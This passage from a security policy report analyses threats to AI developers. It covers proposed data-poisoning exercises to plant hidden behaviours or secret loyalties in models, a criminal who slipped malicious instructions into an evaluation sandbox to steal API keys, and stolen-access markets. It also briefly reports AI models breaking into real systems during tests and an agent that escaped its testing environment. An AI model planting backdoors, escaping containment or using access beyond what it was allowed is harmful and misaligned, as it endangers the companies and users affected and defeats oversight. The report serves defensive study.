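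Poisoning may not yet be able to produce more complicated behaviours. Hu and colleagues planted a fixed command, and they do not know whether poison could make a coding agent add subtle security flaws suited to each program it works on. The most extreme possibility is a secret loyalty, where a model works for the attacker's interests in many situations without any trigger. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that the models of early 2026 were capable of this, and think it unclear whether poisoning pretraining data could ever be precise enough to produce it. These limits also apply to states, whose main advantage in poisoning is their greater ability to recruit and support insiders.

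Developers could learn much more from a test at realistic scale. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US government organise exercises in which private security companies try to poison leading models. The organisers could compare small groups with states by giving one team about ten people with AI agents and another a state's staff and money. Each team would try the attack as an outside publisher, then as a supplier and finally as an insider. They would use a private copy of web data so that nothing reached a public model. The developer would apply its usual filters and post-training, and auditors who did not know the planted behaviour would search for it.

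The organisers should count an attempt as a success only if the behaviour survived, the auditors missed it and the attacker could have used it. A full training run for every attempt would be too expensive, but a developer could resume the training of a half-trained model, as Souly and colleagues did in some experiments to save money. If the small team succeeded when it acted as a supplier but failed when it published material as an outsider, developers would have more reason to check their contractors than to worry about strangers' websites.

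## Can non-state groups sustain attacks on AI companies?

Criminals repeatedly attacked the AI industry in 2026, often by breaking into smaller companies that AI developers and their customers depend on. But no gang is publicly known to have stayed inside a leading developer for months, as state hackers have done in other industries.

An attack is sustained if the attackers keep trying, change their approach when it fails, keep the access they gain, and attack the target through several of its suppliers at once. Few attacks have all four features. For example, a gang might send AI agents against the same company every day and never get in, and a spy who reads a company's messages for a year might have broken in only once.

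An AI developer has many suppliers that attackers could target. It rents computers, builds on open-source software, buys training data from contractors and may let outside companies test its models before release. Any of these suppliers may hold passwords, API keys or data that would help an intruder, even if the developer's own defences are good.

### From hotel bookings to AI companies

The clearest example of a criminal pursuing a leading AI developer is GTG-50020, an attacker Anthropic describes in its September 2026 report. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's label for attackers who misuse AI. The attacker speaks Russian, is financially motivated, and previously broke into hotel-booking and financial-technology platforms. They took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it through extortion or a sale on dark-web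 forums.

The attacker then used the same methods against an AI vendor. The vendor ran automated evaluations in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from everything else. The attacker slipped malicious instructions into the sandbox and obtained the credentials stored there, including the vendor's production API keys for several AI providers. The attacker's software switched to these keys automatically, so the vendor was soon paying for further attacks on itself and on unrelated companies.

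A follow-on campaign from the same infrastructure attacked about thirty AI companies in around four days. The attacker had found one path that worked and reused it with small changes for each company. The attacker used publicly available attack frameworks. In one workflow, the attacker chose the targets and AI agents explored them, tried to get in and rechecked whatever seemed to work. A second workflow attacked live web applications without human supervision.

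The attacker's stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. They tried more than a dozen ways to get it, and all of them failed. According to Anthropic, the attacker never broke into its systems, and all the stolen keys came from its customers. Access to a model usually means being able to send it requests, which is far less than having a copy of its weights. Anthropic does not explain what the attacker wanted the model for. The attacker could have sold early access to it or used it for further break-ins.

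The case is strong evidence of intent, because the attacker had an explicit goal and kept looking for new ways to achieve it. Other groups seem to have similar aims. Anthropic reports attempts to access restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes, which open these models to selected users. A company that tests unreleased models may therefore attract criminals who would otherwise ignore it.

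The attacker's reach is harder to judge. Anthropic describes one vendor that lost its keys but does not say how many of the thirty companies the attacker entered. The campaign shows that one criminal operation can attack thirty companies in four days, but not how many it can breach. The attacker failed more than a dozen times at the main goal, which suggests that a leading developer's defences could stop them, at least along the paths they tried. But Anthropic was both the target and the only source, so outsiders cannot tell how close any attempt came.

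GTG-50020 kept trying, adapted, and attacked much of an industry at once. Anthropic does not report that the group held access to any AI company for long. The group had other ways to make money, including an automated system for opening verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces under false pretences. Criminals who can earn money from fraud between attempts can keep going without a government's budget.

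### The market in stolen AI access

An attacker who breaks into an AI supplier but finds no secret model can still profit by stealing a key. They can sell the key or use it to run attacks at the owner's expense and under the owner's name. A criminal market for such keys has developed.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2 November 2026) describes the theft of organisations' access to large language models. The security firm Sysdig dates the practice to May 2024 and says it has since become an industrialised criminal marketplace. Google's investigators found victims in finance, retail, technology and transport. In several cases, the thieves switched on AI services that the victim had never used on its cloud account.

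Groups that steal access to AI models have begun to specialise. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports that some groups focus on breaking in, while others run what Google calls "LLM Mixers", gateways that pool stolen access and pass paying customers' requests through it. Anthropic describes fraudulent resellers that work in much the same way, adding new stolen keys as the old ones run out.

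One service offered unlimited use of advanced models for only about $60 a month and left a victim company with almost $1 million in costs, according to *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026). At another organisation, thieves made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, or about 17 a second. Some victims faced more than $100,000 in charges in a single day.

A year's subscription at $60 a month costs $720, within the $1,000 budget of an OC1 amateur on RAND's scale. If the service works as advertised, the price of AI no longer does much to limit how long a small group can keep attacking. The attacker also doesn't need an account in their own name, so if a developer bans one stolen key, the same person may return the next day as a different customer. The lone French-speaking activist in Anthropic's case kept a campaign going for a month this way.

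But buyers in this market are dealing with criminals. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, that advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different AI model. Its software also stole customers' Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers.

In a similar scheme, the malicious software stayed on the victim's computer and looked for new sign-ins. When the victim replaced a stolen key, the software could send the replacement to the thief. If a company keeps cancelling keys without finding the infected machine, its new keys may therefore continue to reach the market for months.

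Sugue quotes Google's John Hultquist, who argues that securing AI access would also protect other organisations from "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks". The market also gives criminals a commercial reason to attack AI suppliers in particular, since one supplier may hold hundreds of customers' keys.

### Intrusions at AI developers and their suppliers

The table lists intrusions that criminals or lone individuals carried out, or may have carried out, at AI developers, their suppliers and hosting firms. Where the attacker is unknown, a state could be responsible.

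| Date | Victim | Attacker | Way in | What the attacker got | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | OpenAI | Reportedly a private individual | A staff forum at the company itself | Details of its AI technology | Unclear |
| November 2025 | Mixpanel, OpenAI's web analytics supplier | Unknown | Mixpanel's systems | Limited data about some OpenAI users | Unclear |
| March 2026 | LiteLLM, software that connects programs to AI models | TeamPCP | A linked break-in at Trivy, a security scanner | Credentials from users' systems | Eight days between the first and last linked break-ins |
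| Spring 2026 | Mercor, a data contractor | Lapsus$ claims responsibility | LiteLLM | Unconfirmed | Unclear |
| April 2026 | Vercel, a hosting firm | Unknown | Context.ai, an AI tool | Limited customer data | Unclear |
| May 2026 | Braintrust, an AI evaluation firm | Unknown | A cloud account | Possible access to customers' AI keys; one customer confirmed affected | Unclear |
| October 2026 | Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies | A well-known criminal group | Fireworks' internal credentials | Account and billing data, and customers' secrets | Found on 6 October; start unclear |
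| October 2026 | Fireworks AI again | Criminals | A cloud provider that hosted its research machines | Billing data, datasets and other AI data | At least 23 to 24 October |
| Autumn 2026 | Railway, a hosting firm | Unknown | A zero-day in its build systems | Customers' AI keys and cloud credentials | Unclear |

Only the first entry is a break-in to a leading developer's own systems. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that the intruder had read discussions among OpenAI's staff but had not reached the systems where the company builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives reportedly thought the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. They did not announce the breach, so it stayed out of public view for more than a year. Other developers may have had similar unreported intrusions, so the short list of breaches at leading developers is weak evidence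 that criminals rarely get in.

The Mixpanel breach exposed information about OpenAI's users without giving the attacker access to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI told customers that the attacker had not obtained chats, passwords or API keys. The stolen data could still help someone deceive those customers, since it identifies who they are.

TeamPCP's campaign comes closest to a sustained attack through suppliers. The group placed malicious code in two versions of LiteLLM, which lets a program use models from many AI companies through one connection. The machines that run LiteLLM therefore often hold access keys for all of those companies. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* explains that the malicious code gathered credentials, tried to spread through the victim's cloud systems and left a hidden way back in. It also ranks the campaign among the most sophisticated of its kind publicly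 documented.

LiteLLM was one of several targets. The attackers moved from Trivy on 19 March to LiteLLM on 24 March and Telnyx, a communications company's software, on 27 March, according to a chronology from the monitoring company Datadog, reported by TechInformed. They reached some organisations through Trivy, a tool that companies run to find security problems. The malicious LiteLLM versions can no longer be downloaded, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, but removing them did not clean the machines that had already installed them.

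If SecurityWeek is right that TeamPCP also carried out the six-hour credential theft that Google described in September, the group was active for months. Each compromised package could lead it to new victims, so it did not need to stay inside any one of them. AI companies that rely on the same open-source software face a sustained threat even if each break-in is brief.

Such a campaign can reach the people who produce training data for AI developers. Mercor, which recruits specialists for this work, confirmed a security incident connected to the LiteLLM compromise but had not confirmed any data theft, according to TechInformed. TechNadu's *Mercor AI Cyberattack Tied to LiteLLM Project Compromise, Lapsus$ Claims Breach* reports that attackers using the Lapsus$ name claimed to have stolen 4 terabytes. Extortionists have reason to exaggerate, so the claim deserves little weight unless Mercor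 or an investigator supports it.

Intruders can also gain access through AI tools and evaluation services, as the breaches at Vercel and Braintrust show. SiliconANGLE's *Developer tooling provider Vercel discloses breach that exposed some users’ data* (2026) traces the Vercel breach to Context.ai, a service that automates business tasks. According to Rescana's *Braintrust AWS Data Breach Prompts Urgent API Key Rotation* (2026), Braintrust told its customers on 5 May to replace any AI keys they had stored with it. One customer was definitely affected, and three more reported suspicious jumps in their AI usage.

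Thieves who breached the cloud hosting firm Railway through a zero-day ran up about $740,000 of usage on stolen AI keys, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000 in fraudulent*. The theft of AI access suggests they were criminals. If so, they were willing to use a scarce kind of exploit against a supplier's customers.

### Two break-ins at Fireworks AI

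Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two intrusions within weeks, and the damage spread to at least three of those customers. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the company discovered the first intrusion on 6 October. Investigators blamed a well-known, financially motivated group, which had stolen account and billing information and customers' secrets, such as the credentials that let one program use another.

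On 23 October, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. A day later, they used the provider to reach Fireworks' development machines and ran their own software there. They obtained more billing records, as well as datasets and other AI-related data.

If the same group carried out both intrusions, it found a new way in within 18 days of being discovered. That single case would show persistence, adaptation and an attack through a supplier. But Greig's account does not establish that one group did both, and criminals who buy and sell access could easily have broken in separately. Two unrelated break-ins would suggest that AI suppliers have become popular targets, so a company may face continuous pressure from groups that are not working together.

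David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, reports that Uber, Cursor and Notion each traced an incident of their own to Fireworks. At Uber, the attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for the supplier, without setting off Uber's alerts.

Cursor, which makes AI coding software, had given Fireworks, an AI supplier, a key to stored records of its coding agents' work. Those records contained credentials that nobody had removed, and someone used the credentials to place a tampered Claude Code extension in Cursor's copy of an extension marketplace. The break-in at Fireworks had led to altered software at Cursor that could have threatened Cursor's users too.

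*Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Notion, a maker of workplace software, lost chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of its customers' workspaces. Fireworks first told Notion about an incident on 2 November and warned four days later that attackers might have accessed Notion customers' data. Notion cut its connection to Fireworks more than a week after the second break-in, which shows how much time a supplier's delay can give an intruder.

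### Incidents that do not belong in the record

Some well-publicised incidents at AI companies and their suppliers involved no criminals. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI's models got into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test. The incident shows how exposed AI companies can be.

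WorkOS, which supplies sign-in software, was also breached by a stray AI agent. On 4 November, *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) placed the breach in a series that included thefts of AI access. The company's investigation later found that a security researcher's agent had escaped its testing environment (WorkOS, *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident*, 2026). Anyone who counted the attack as criminal based on the first reports would have been wrong.

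Baseten, which runs AI models for other companies, had a serious security weakness, but no hostile intrusion has been publicly confirmed. *We wanted to use Baseten for inference* (Schapiro, 2026) describes how Strix, which makes an autonomous hacking agent, checked Baseten before becoming a customer. The agent took about 25 minutes to find a working access token with administrative control of Baseten's main product code. Baseten cancelled the token by the following afternoon.

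Strix has a commercial interest in reporting impressive results from its own product. Even so, the token still worked in July 2026, though it came from software that Baseten built in March 2023. A criminal who copied it at the start could have waited three years to use it.

### Short raids and long stays

Sceptics can reasonably object that most of these attacks were brief. GTG-50020 attacked the thirty companies in about four days, and the linked compromises of Trivy, LiteLLM and Telnyx took eight days, while state spies often stay hidden in a single network for months. No published criminal case involves attackers staying inside an AI developer for close to a year.

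An attacker can steal API keys or customer data in a short intrusion, but stealing an unreleased model requires having access when the developer finishes training it, or learning that it is finished in time to break in again. An attacker would probably need months of access to follow a developer's research or quietly alter its work.

States have shown that they can combine long-term access to networks with new uses of AI. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) describes UNC6508, a group linked to China that has targeted academic, medical and military research organisations in North America. Google suspects the group of running AI models inside cloud systems it had already broken into. This lets the hackers use the victim's computing power and makes their activity harder for outsiders, including AI companies, to see.

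One argument that small groups are catching up is that AI can now do much of the work of keeping access to victims' systems. Anthropic describes scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access tokens and copied files from victims' cloud storage without human involvement. The same attackers used AI to register their own devices with a victim organisation so that the devices looked legitimate. Intruders used to need staff to do this routine work across many victims.

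The hackers in that case were the Russia-linked group, so it is evidence that a state can automate persistence, but the routine doesn't require a government. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates created new credentials inside their victims' accounts so that they would keep access if the victims changed their keys. The criminals behind the fake AI services had software that collected each replacement key as the victim created it.

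Automation helps an intruder keep access that nobody is looking for, but it is less useful once the company discovers the intrusion. The company can then cancel every credential, remove unfamiliar devices and rebuild the affected machines, leaving the intruder's software with no access to renew. Frequent automatic activity may also make discovery more likely, and the NCSC considers today's attack frameworks noisy.

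The Uber case shows the risk of relying on that noise, because the attacker got in with a supplier's valid credentials and triggered no alerts. Baseten's old token suggests another way for a small group to imitate a state's patience. The group could collect forgotten keys and wait, rather than hide inside a network for three years. A key is much less secure than a hidden foothold, because its owner can cancel it at any time without knowing that anyone has copied it. But keeping a key takes almost no effort, and a group with thousands could lose most of them and still have some that work.

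Money is also less of an obstacle than in ordinary espionage, where a group normally earns nothing until it gets the secret it is after. A gang that spent a year trying to reach one secret model might fund the campaign along the way by selling stolen AI access, extorting suppliers or using the suppliers' keys to pay for its next attempt.

On balance, non-state groups can already sustain attacks on the AI industry, especially through suppliers. They have tried repeatedly, adapted, and used one company's access to attack another. AI has probably made it easier for them to keep their access, but the public cases do not show whether they could remain inside a well-defended developer whose security team was searching for them.

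### Dates that investigators could publish

The Fireworks investigation could settle part of the question. The company hired Unit 42, the incident-response arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, which may be able to tell whether one group carried out both intrusions. If one group did, and it had no government help, this would be a confirmed case of criminals losing access to an AI company and regaining it through another supplier. Fireworks could also publish the date of the first intrusion, which would show how long the intruder had access before being discovered.

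AI developers could publish the same information about their own systems without revealing the intruder's method: when the intruder first got in, when they lost access and whether they came back. OpenAI's 2023 breach shows why voluntary announcements are not enough. The dates would be most useful if an outside investigator could check that the developer had included every serious intrusion.

If a gang without government help stayed inside a leading AI developer's systems for six months, or kept returning after the developer removed it, that would show that criminals can sustain the kind of attack developers expect from states.

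## How AI threat models could be revised

Developers could revise their threat models in five main ways. They could describe attackers by capability instead of identity, keep RAND's attacker levels but move some non-state groups up, assume that state techniques reach criminals after a set delay, or treat suppliers and evaluators as part of their own defences. They could also change little and fix basic weaknesses first. A company can combine most of these options, though their costs differ a lot.

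### Describing attackers by capability

A company that took this approach would plan for, say, ten skilled people with AI agents, six months and $1 million, whoever employs them, rather than for "criminals". Anthropic's safety policy already does something similar when it describes one class of attacker by money and training. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic argues that sophistication no longer shows who is behind an operation. If so, a security team in the middle of an attack cannot tell whether it faces a gang or a government, which is a practical reason to go further.

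*Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, also supports the change. The firm warns that past signs of capability may no longer be a reliable way to classify attackers, and advises companies to reconsider the assumption that unsophisticated attackers pose little risk.

RAND's scale would need only modest changes, because its definitions already take precedence over the example attackers named in each level's title. The harder problem is that OC4 and OC5 combine skill with state resources. A company could rate these separately, with one score for skilled labour (including AI agents) and others for money, ability to stay hidden, long-held access and legal protection. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates would then score high on labour and low on staying hidden, which is more useful to a defender than a single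 OC3 rating.

An attacker's identity still matters because it helps predict what they want. A company that knew only an attacker's skill and budget might not prepare for a ransom demand. To avoid this, it can record likely goals alongside capability, then use capability to choose its defences and goals to plan its response.

### Moving some groups up RAND's scale

This option has less explicit support than the others. The closest support is Anthropic's advice to assume that any motivated attacker can get the capabilities it describes, but that advice does not mention RAND's levels.

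Good evidence supports moving some lone operators from OC2 to OC3, since one person with Claude attacked organisations on a scale that used to take a team. This would change little for a developer that already meets SL3, but would matter more to smaller suppliers that had planned only for OC2.

Moving gangs to OC4 is much harder to justify. No public case shows a gang without government help staying hidden for a year in a well-defended company. The move would also be expensive, because SL4 requires much stronger defences than SL3.

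A cheaper revision would rate non-state groups as more capable only for particular attack routes. RAND's experts thought eight of the 38 routes to model weights were out of reach for attackers below OC4. If they rescored the routes and decided that a small team with AI could now use two of those eight, a company could add defences against those two without paying for the rest of SL4. However, this could leave the company defending against individual methods while attackers find new ones. Regular rescoring would help, but it probably wouldn't catch every change in time.

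### Assuming that state techniques spread after a delay

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) sets out a model that supports this option. After one developer has shown that an AI capability is possible, better chips, more efficient algorithms and shared know-how usually make it cheaper for others to copy over time, so more actors find it worth acquiring. Export controls and limits on cloud access raise the cost, but they only delay the spread. The model is about AI capabilities, not hacking techniques, but AI-run intrusion involves both.

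The public record gives a few rough dates for the delay:

- Coruna, the iPhone exploit kit, went from a surveillance company's customer in February 2025 to criminals by the end of that year.
- Anthropic detected a Chinese state campaign run largely by AI in September 2025, and a lone activist was running AI agents against political parties by the following spring.
- The UK's AI Security Institute puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks.

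A delay of less than a year fits all three examples, but three is a small sample, and the first two dates show when investigators noticed a technique, not when attackers first used it. Nobody outside government can measure the delay for techniques that states have kept secret. Some advantages, such as ten years of hidden access to a supplier, may never spread.

Even a rough estimate of how long state techniques take to reach criminals matters to a company that builds slowly. Suppose a secure facility takes three years to build and state techniques reach criminals after one. When the facility opens, criminals will be using the techniques that states had two years after construction began. If the company designed it to stop only what states could do when construction began, it would already be behind the criminals.

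A company could assume different delays for different techniques, since a single figure would be too crude. It could assume months for software and much longer for hardware tampering, then revise both figures as new cases appear. Sytsma recommends using the time gained through controls to protect the other inputs an attacker needs to turn an AI capability into harm, because those inputs may stay scarce after the models have spread.

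### Counting suppliers and evaluators

An AI developer's threat model should probably cover every company that holds its data or keys, or has early access to its models. Criminals have already targeted AI vendors and evaluators to reach restricted models, and the breaches at Fireworks AI spread to several of its customers. Anthropic advises organisations to protect AI keys and the connections they build around AI agents as seriously as the credentials for their main systems.

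Thiergart and colleagues include suppliers in the draft SL5 standard. A developer would rank suppliers by how critical they are, assess them continuously and pass its security requirements down to their subcontractors. It would also hold outside data in an isolated area until automated checks and human reviewers had cleared it. Supply-chain checks are also for companies concerned about non-state attackers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce them at the third level of their scale for protecting research insights, which matches the capability of criminal syndicates.

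The developer would ask what an intruder could reach through each supplier. That might include the developer's own credentials, as when a key Cursor had given to Fireworks led to credentials Cursor had stored. The developer could then give each supplier a separate key with an expiry date and a spending limit, and remove credentials from any records it shares.

A small evaluation firm may not be able to afford security as strong as a large developer's, and if developers drop such firms, fewer outsiders will test their models. Developers could instead let evaluators work inside the developers' own secure systems. That would reduce evaluators' costs but give developers more control over how they work, so evaluators would need a written right to choose their tests and publish the results.

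### Fixing basic weaknesses first

The NCSC gives this option its strongest support. According to Martin, the agency has repeatedly said that AI has not made established security practices obsolete but has reduced the margin for error for organisations that neglect them. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* raises a related concern, that attention to the most advanced models may leave ordinary problems unaddressed, such as poor authentication, phishing and unchecked software suppliers.

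*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during the companies' own security evaluations that summer. In most cases they used basic means, including exposed credentials. This is some evidence that fixing such weaknesses would stop many attackers at every level, since even very capable models mostly relied on them.

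But "change little" understates what the NCSC now recommends. In a December post, it said that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations", and it wants companies to install security fixes within hours. The measures are familiar, but few companies carry them out that quickly. Waiting for more evidence can also be risky. In late September, Martin wrote that nobody had observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record number of software fixes. Two months later, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September.

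Basic measures also do little about a trusted employee who copies the weights or alters training data, so a developer needs other protections too. It still has good reason to start with the basic measures, since they cost less than a new facility and also block the ordinary operations of states.

### Estimating the number of thefts

A simple formula can help a company decide which attackers deserve most attention:

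**Expected successful thefts a year = the sum, over attacker types, of number of groups × attempts per group × chance that an attempt succeeds**

Researchers have used similar calculations for AI-assisted attacks on other victims. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine risk models that estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm results. Human experts and language models simulating experts made the estimates based on AI models' scores on hacking benchmarks.

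The figures below are invented and show only how the formula works.

| Attackers | Groups | Attempts per group a year | Chance of success | Expected thefts a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 4 | 1 | 20% | 0.8 |
| Criminals, before uplift from AI | 50 | 0.1 | 1% | 0.05 |
| Criminals, after uplift from AI | 50 | 0.5 | 5% | 1.25 |

Before the uplift, criminals account for about 6% of expected thefts, and a company could reasonably concentrate on states. Afterwards they account for about 61%, even though each criminal attempt is still only a quarter as likely to succeed as a state's. Criminals now make five times as many attempts and succeed five times as often per attempt, which multiplies their expected thefts by 25.

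The company can use this without knowing criminals' exact chance of success. With 25 attempts a year, criminals would match the states' 0.8 thefts if each attempt had a 3.2% chance of success. The company can then ask whether its defences keep the chance clearly below 3.2%. A few test attacks could not distinguish a 1% chance from a 5% chance, but they might show that the chance is closer to 50%.

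### Why the total can mislead

The formula doesn't account for whether attacks succeed or fail together. If the 25 criminal attempts were independent, there would be about a 72% chance of at least one theft in a year. But many criminals use the same public attack frameworks. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the frameworks can beat the company's defences, in which case all 25 attempts succeed, and that otherwise all 25 fail. The expected number of thefts is still 1.25, but the chance of at least one is only 5%.

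One good defence can therefore stop many similar attackers. If the company blocked nine-tenths of the criminal attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, expected thefts by criminals would fall from 1.25 to 0.125, while expected thefts by states might hardly change. Dividing the security budget in proportion to expected thefts would be a mistake, because the larger source may be much cheaper to reduce. However, this protection can fail all at once when somebody updates the shared framework.

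The harm from a theft also depends on who commits it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a theft by a state does 100 units of harm and a theft by criminals does 10. States then cause 80 expected units a year and criminals 12.5. If the criminals published the weights, each of their thefts might do 100 units of harm, for an expected total of 125 a year. But a second thief who published the same weights would add very little harm, so multiplying the number of thefts by the harm per theft would overstate the damage.

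*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) includes harm in its formula, which multiplies the number of opportunities for attack by the extra volume that AI makes possible, the chance of success and the harm per success, and adjusts for how widely the developer has released the model. It adapts RAND's five levels to criminals and states that use AI against other victims, so its figures would not apply to the theft of model weights. The paper says a mature version would need better inputs, such as structured expert estimates, incident data, cyber-range results and audited tests of safeguards.

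The rate of weight theft is even harder to estimate because there is no public record of successful thefts of leading closed models. Data poisoning and long intrusions would need separate estimates because they require different resources. The formula is most useful for showing which assumption affects the result most. A company that reported the total to its board as a forecast would greatly overstate what it knows.

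### When the attacker is not a state

Threats of punishment work less well against most non-state groups than against governments. A government that catches another government stealing can expel diplomats, restrict trade or threaten retaliation. A gang has no embassy or power grid to threaten, and its members may already be wanted by the police. Sanctions can make stolen money harder to spend, but a lone activist who wants publicity may have little to lose.

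The difference between deterring states and deterring non-state groups is smaller than it first appears. Years of sanctions have not stopped North Korea from stealing cryptocurrency. Police can also arrest criminals, seize their servers and freeze their money, which they cannot do to a foreign ministry. These methods depend on where the group lives. If a government shelters it, other countries may have to put pressure on that government, as China did over the scam compounds in Myanmar.

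Sanctions are more likely to deter companies than other non-state attackers, because companies have the most to lose. A threat model that lists every non-state group as impossible to deter would be wrong about a large AI company that wanted a rival's weights. But a developer facing criminals or activists should rely mainly on making theft difficult, because punishment will often come too late or not at all.

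A criminal who stole model weights may demand payment for keeping quiet, whereas a spy would want to keep the theft secret. Anthropic reports that when the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates break into a software provider, they often threaten to release both the provider's data and its customers' data. An AI developer could therefore face a ransom demand over data stolen from a supplier.

Developers can decide in advance who may approve a ransom payment, which authorities to call and how to warn other companies if a dangerous model is about to become public. They also need a plan for stolen weights, which nobody can recall whether or not the developer pays.

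### Rules that name non-state threats

A law or code that requires protection against "non-state" threats becomes more demanding as those threats grow, even if its wording stays the same. The EU's Code, for example, requires signatories to plan for non-state external threats. A company might comply today with defences against a ten-person gang, but later need defences against a gang with hundreds of capable AI agents.

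A rule that updates automatically has an advantage, since legislators are slow. But companies can fairly object that they cannot budget for a requirement with no fixed level, and that they might learn what it meant only after a breach. A regulator could address this by publishing a description of a reference attacker each year, specifying its number of people, budget, time and AI tools. Companies would then know what kind of attacker they had to stop and have some warning before the requirement changed.

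That solution works only if the regulator keeps the description current. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) report in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* that an independent review found the US Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for high-risk chemical facilities in more than a decade. A description of a reference attacker written in 2016 would be almost useless now, so the description should probably expire if nobody renews it.

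Rules that name only states have the opposite problem. Mitch and colleagues offer a sample standard that requires developers to stop "sophisticated nation-state actors" from reaching or altering their weights. Defences that meet this standard should also stop most gangs, but a company breached by criminals could argue that the rule did not cover them. Describing attackers by capability would avoid this argument.

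### The cost to research

The strictest security would change how AI researchers work. Under the draft SL5 standard, the most sensitive model weights would sit in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a network that is also cut off from the outside world. Only tested and signed code could run there. Each enclave would occupy a single building, and any transfer above a set limit would require encrypted physical drives.

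Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make training one model across several sites impossible, or require a very different method. One speculative idea is to carry updates between sites once a day. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the top levels of protection for research insights might also require companies to limit remote work. Researchers who dislike such conditions could take their knowledge to a less careful competitor.

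Security is less of a burden if a company applies the strictest rules to only a few assets. The SL5 draft leaves each company to decide which models need the draft's protections, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise leave companies to decide which insights are worth protecting. The SL5 draft also lets AI models run research experiments outside the enclaves, but only on the isolated network. A theft can also slow a company down, because the company may lose its lead and spend months rebuilding its systems.

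Still, a developer worried only about today's criminals would struggle to justify SL5. Its researchers would have to work under all the restrictions needed to defend against a thousand state experts, when better control of keys, suppliers and outgoing data might be enough to stop criminals. The case for SL5 rests mainly on the threat from states, and on the possibility that their methods will spread to other groups.

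### The time needed to build defences

High security also takes years to achieve. The SL5 Task Force began work in March 2025 and wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft concentrates on the slowest work, such as building facilities, buying hardware and developing an organisation's skills. Chip makers need years to add security features, so AI companies have to ask for them while the chips are still being designed. Companies may also need the government's help to vet staff thoroughly.

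A company could object to spending heavily against a threat that might look different by 2029. The task force responds that companies should prepare early without working under the full restrictions at once. Thiergart and colleagues say the aim is to let companies activate SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. The company would still pay for buildings and hardware it might never fully use, but its researchers could work more freely until the threat justified the full restrictions.

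Taking six months to activate defences could still be too slow. Open-weight models take about that long to match the cyber abilities of the best closed ones, so a company that waited for criminals to show a new ability would have its defences active half a year after they had it. It would do better to start when a closed model first shows the ability, even at the risk of a false alarm. Replacing old keys and limiting suppliers' access can be done within weeks, so the long timetable for SL5 is no reason to postpone them.

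### Small firms and enforcement

In a RAND study, Mitch and colleagues looked at how seven US compliance regimes, in fields such as nuclear power, health care and payment cards, get companies to follow security rules. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They found that strict rules can favour large firms. Small health-care providers struggled to complete required risk assessments because they lacked in-house experts, and many defence start-ups with fewer than 50 employees called security rules a significant barrier to government work.

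The study compares four approaches to AI security. The ratings are the researchers' judgements.

| Approach | Who takes part | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | All developers of high-risk models | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that sell to the US government | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Developers that volunteer | Medium to low | Low |
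| Self-regulation with government help | Developers that choose to cooperate | Low | Low |

Only the first approach is rated as able to defend against states, and it is also the hardest on industry. Mitch and colleagues suggest reducing the burden by matching the rules to the risk. In their example, developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would face regular audits and test attacks by the government, while those below 10^23 would register their models, meet basic standards and certify their own compliance. They also suggest capping fines at a share of revenue, such as 2%. US programmes for defence contractors already offer small businesses free advice and training.

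These tiers would help small developers but fit suppliers badly. An evaluation firm or a data contractor may train no large models, so it would fall outside tiers based on training compute, even if it held keys to every leading developer's systems. The proposal covers such firms only indirectly, since higher-risk developers would be asked to assess weaknesses in their supply chains. A regulator worried about criminals would do better to set a supplier's tier by what an intruder could reach through it.

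Lightening the rules by letting companies check themselves has worked poorly. The US Defense Department at first let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. When auditors examined a sample of contractors in 2019, they found that some lacked multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at sign-in. Health regulators also found widespread failures once they began auditing organisations that had assessed themselves. Criminals exploit such basic weaknesses, so even modest rules need independent checks.

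Independent checks also require staff. The office that enforces US health-privacy rules lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and breaches rose. AI regulation should be easier in one respect, because there are few leading developers and inspectors could get to know each of them, though including their suppliers would make the job much larger.

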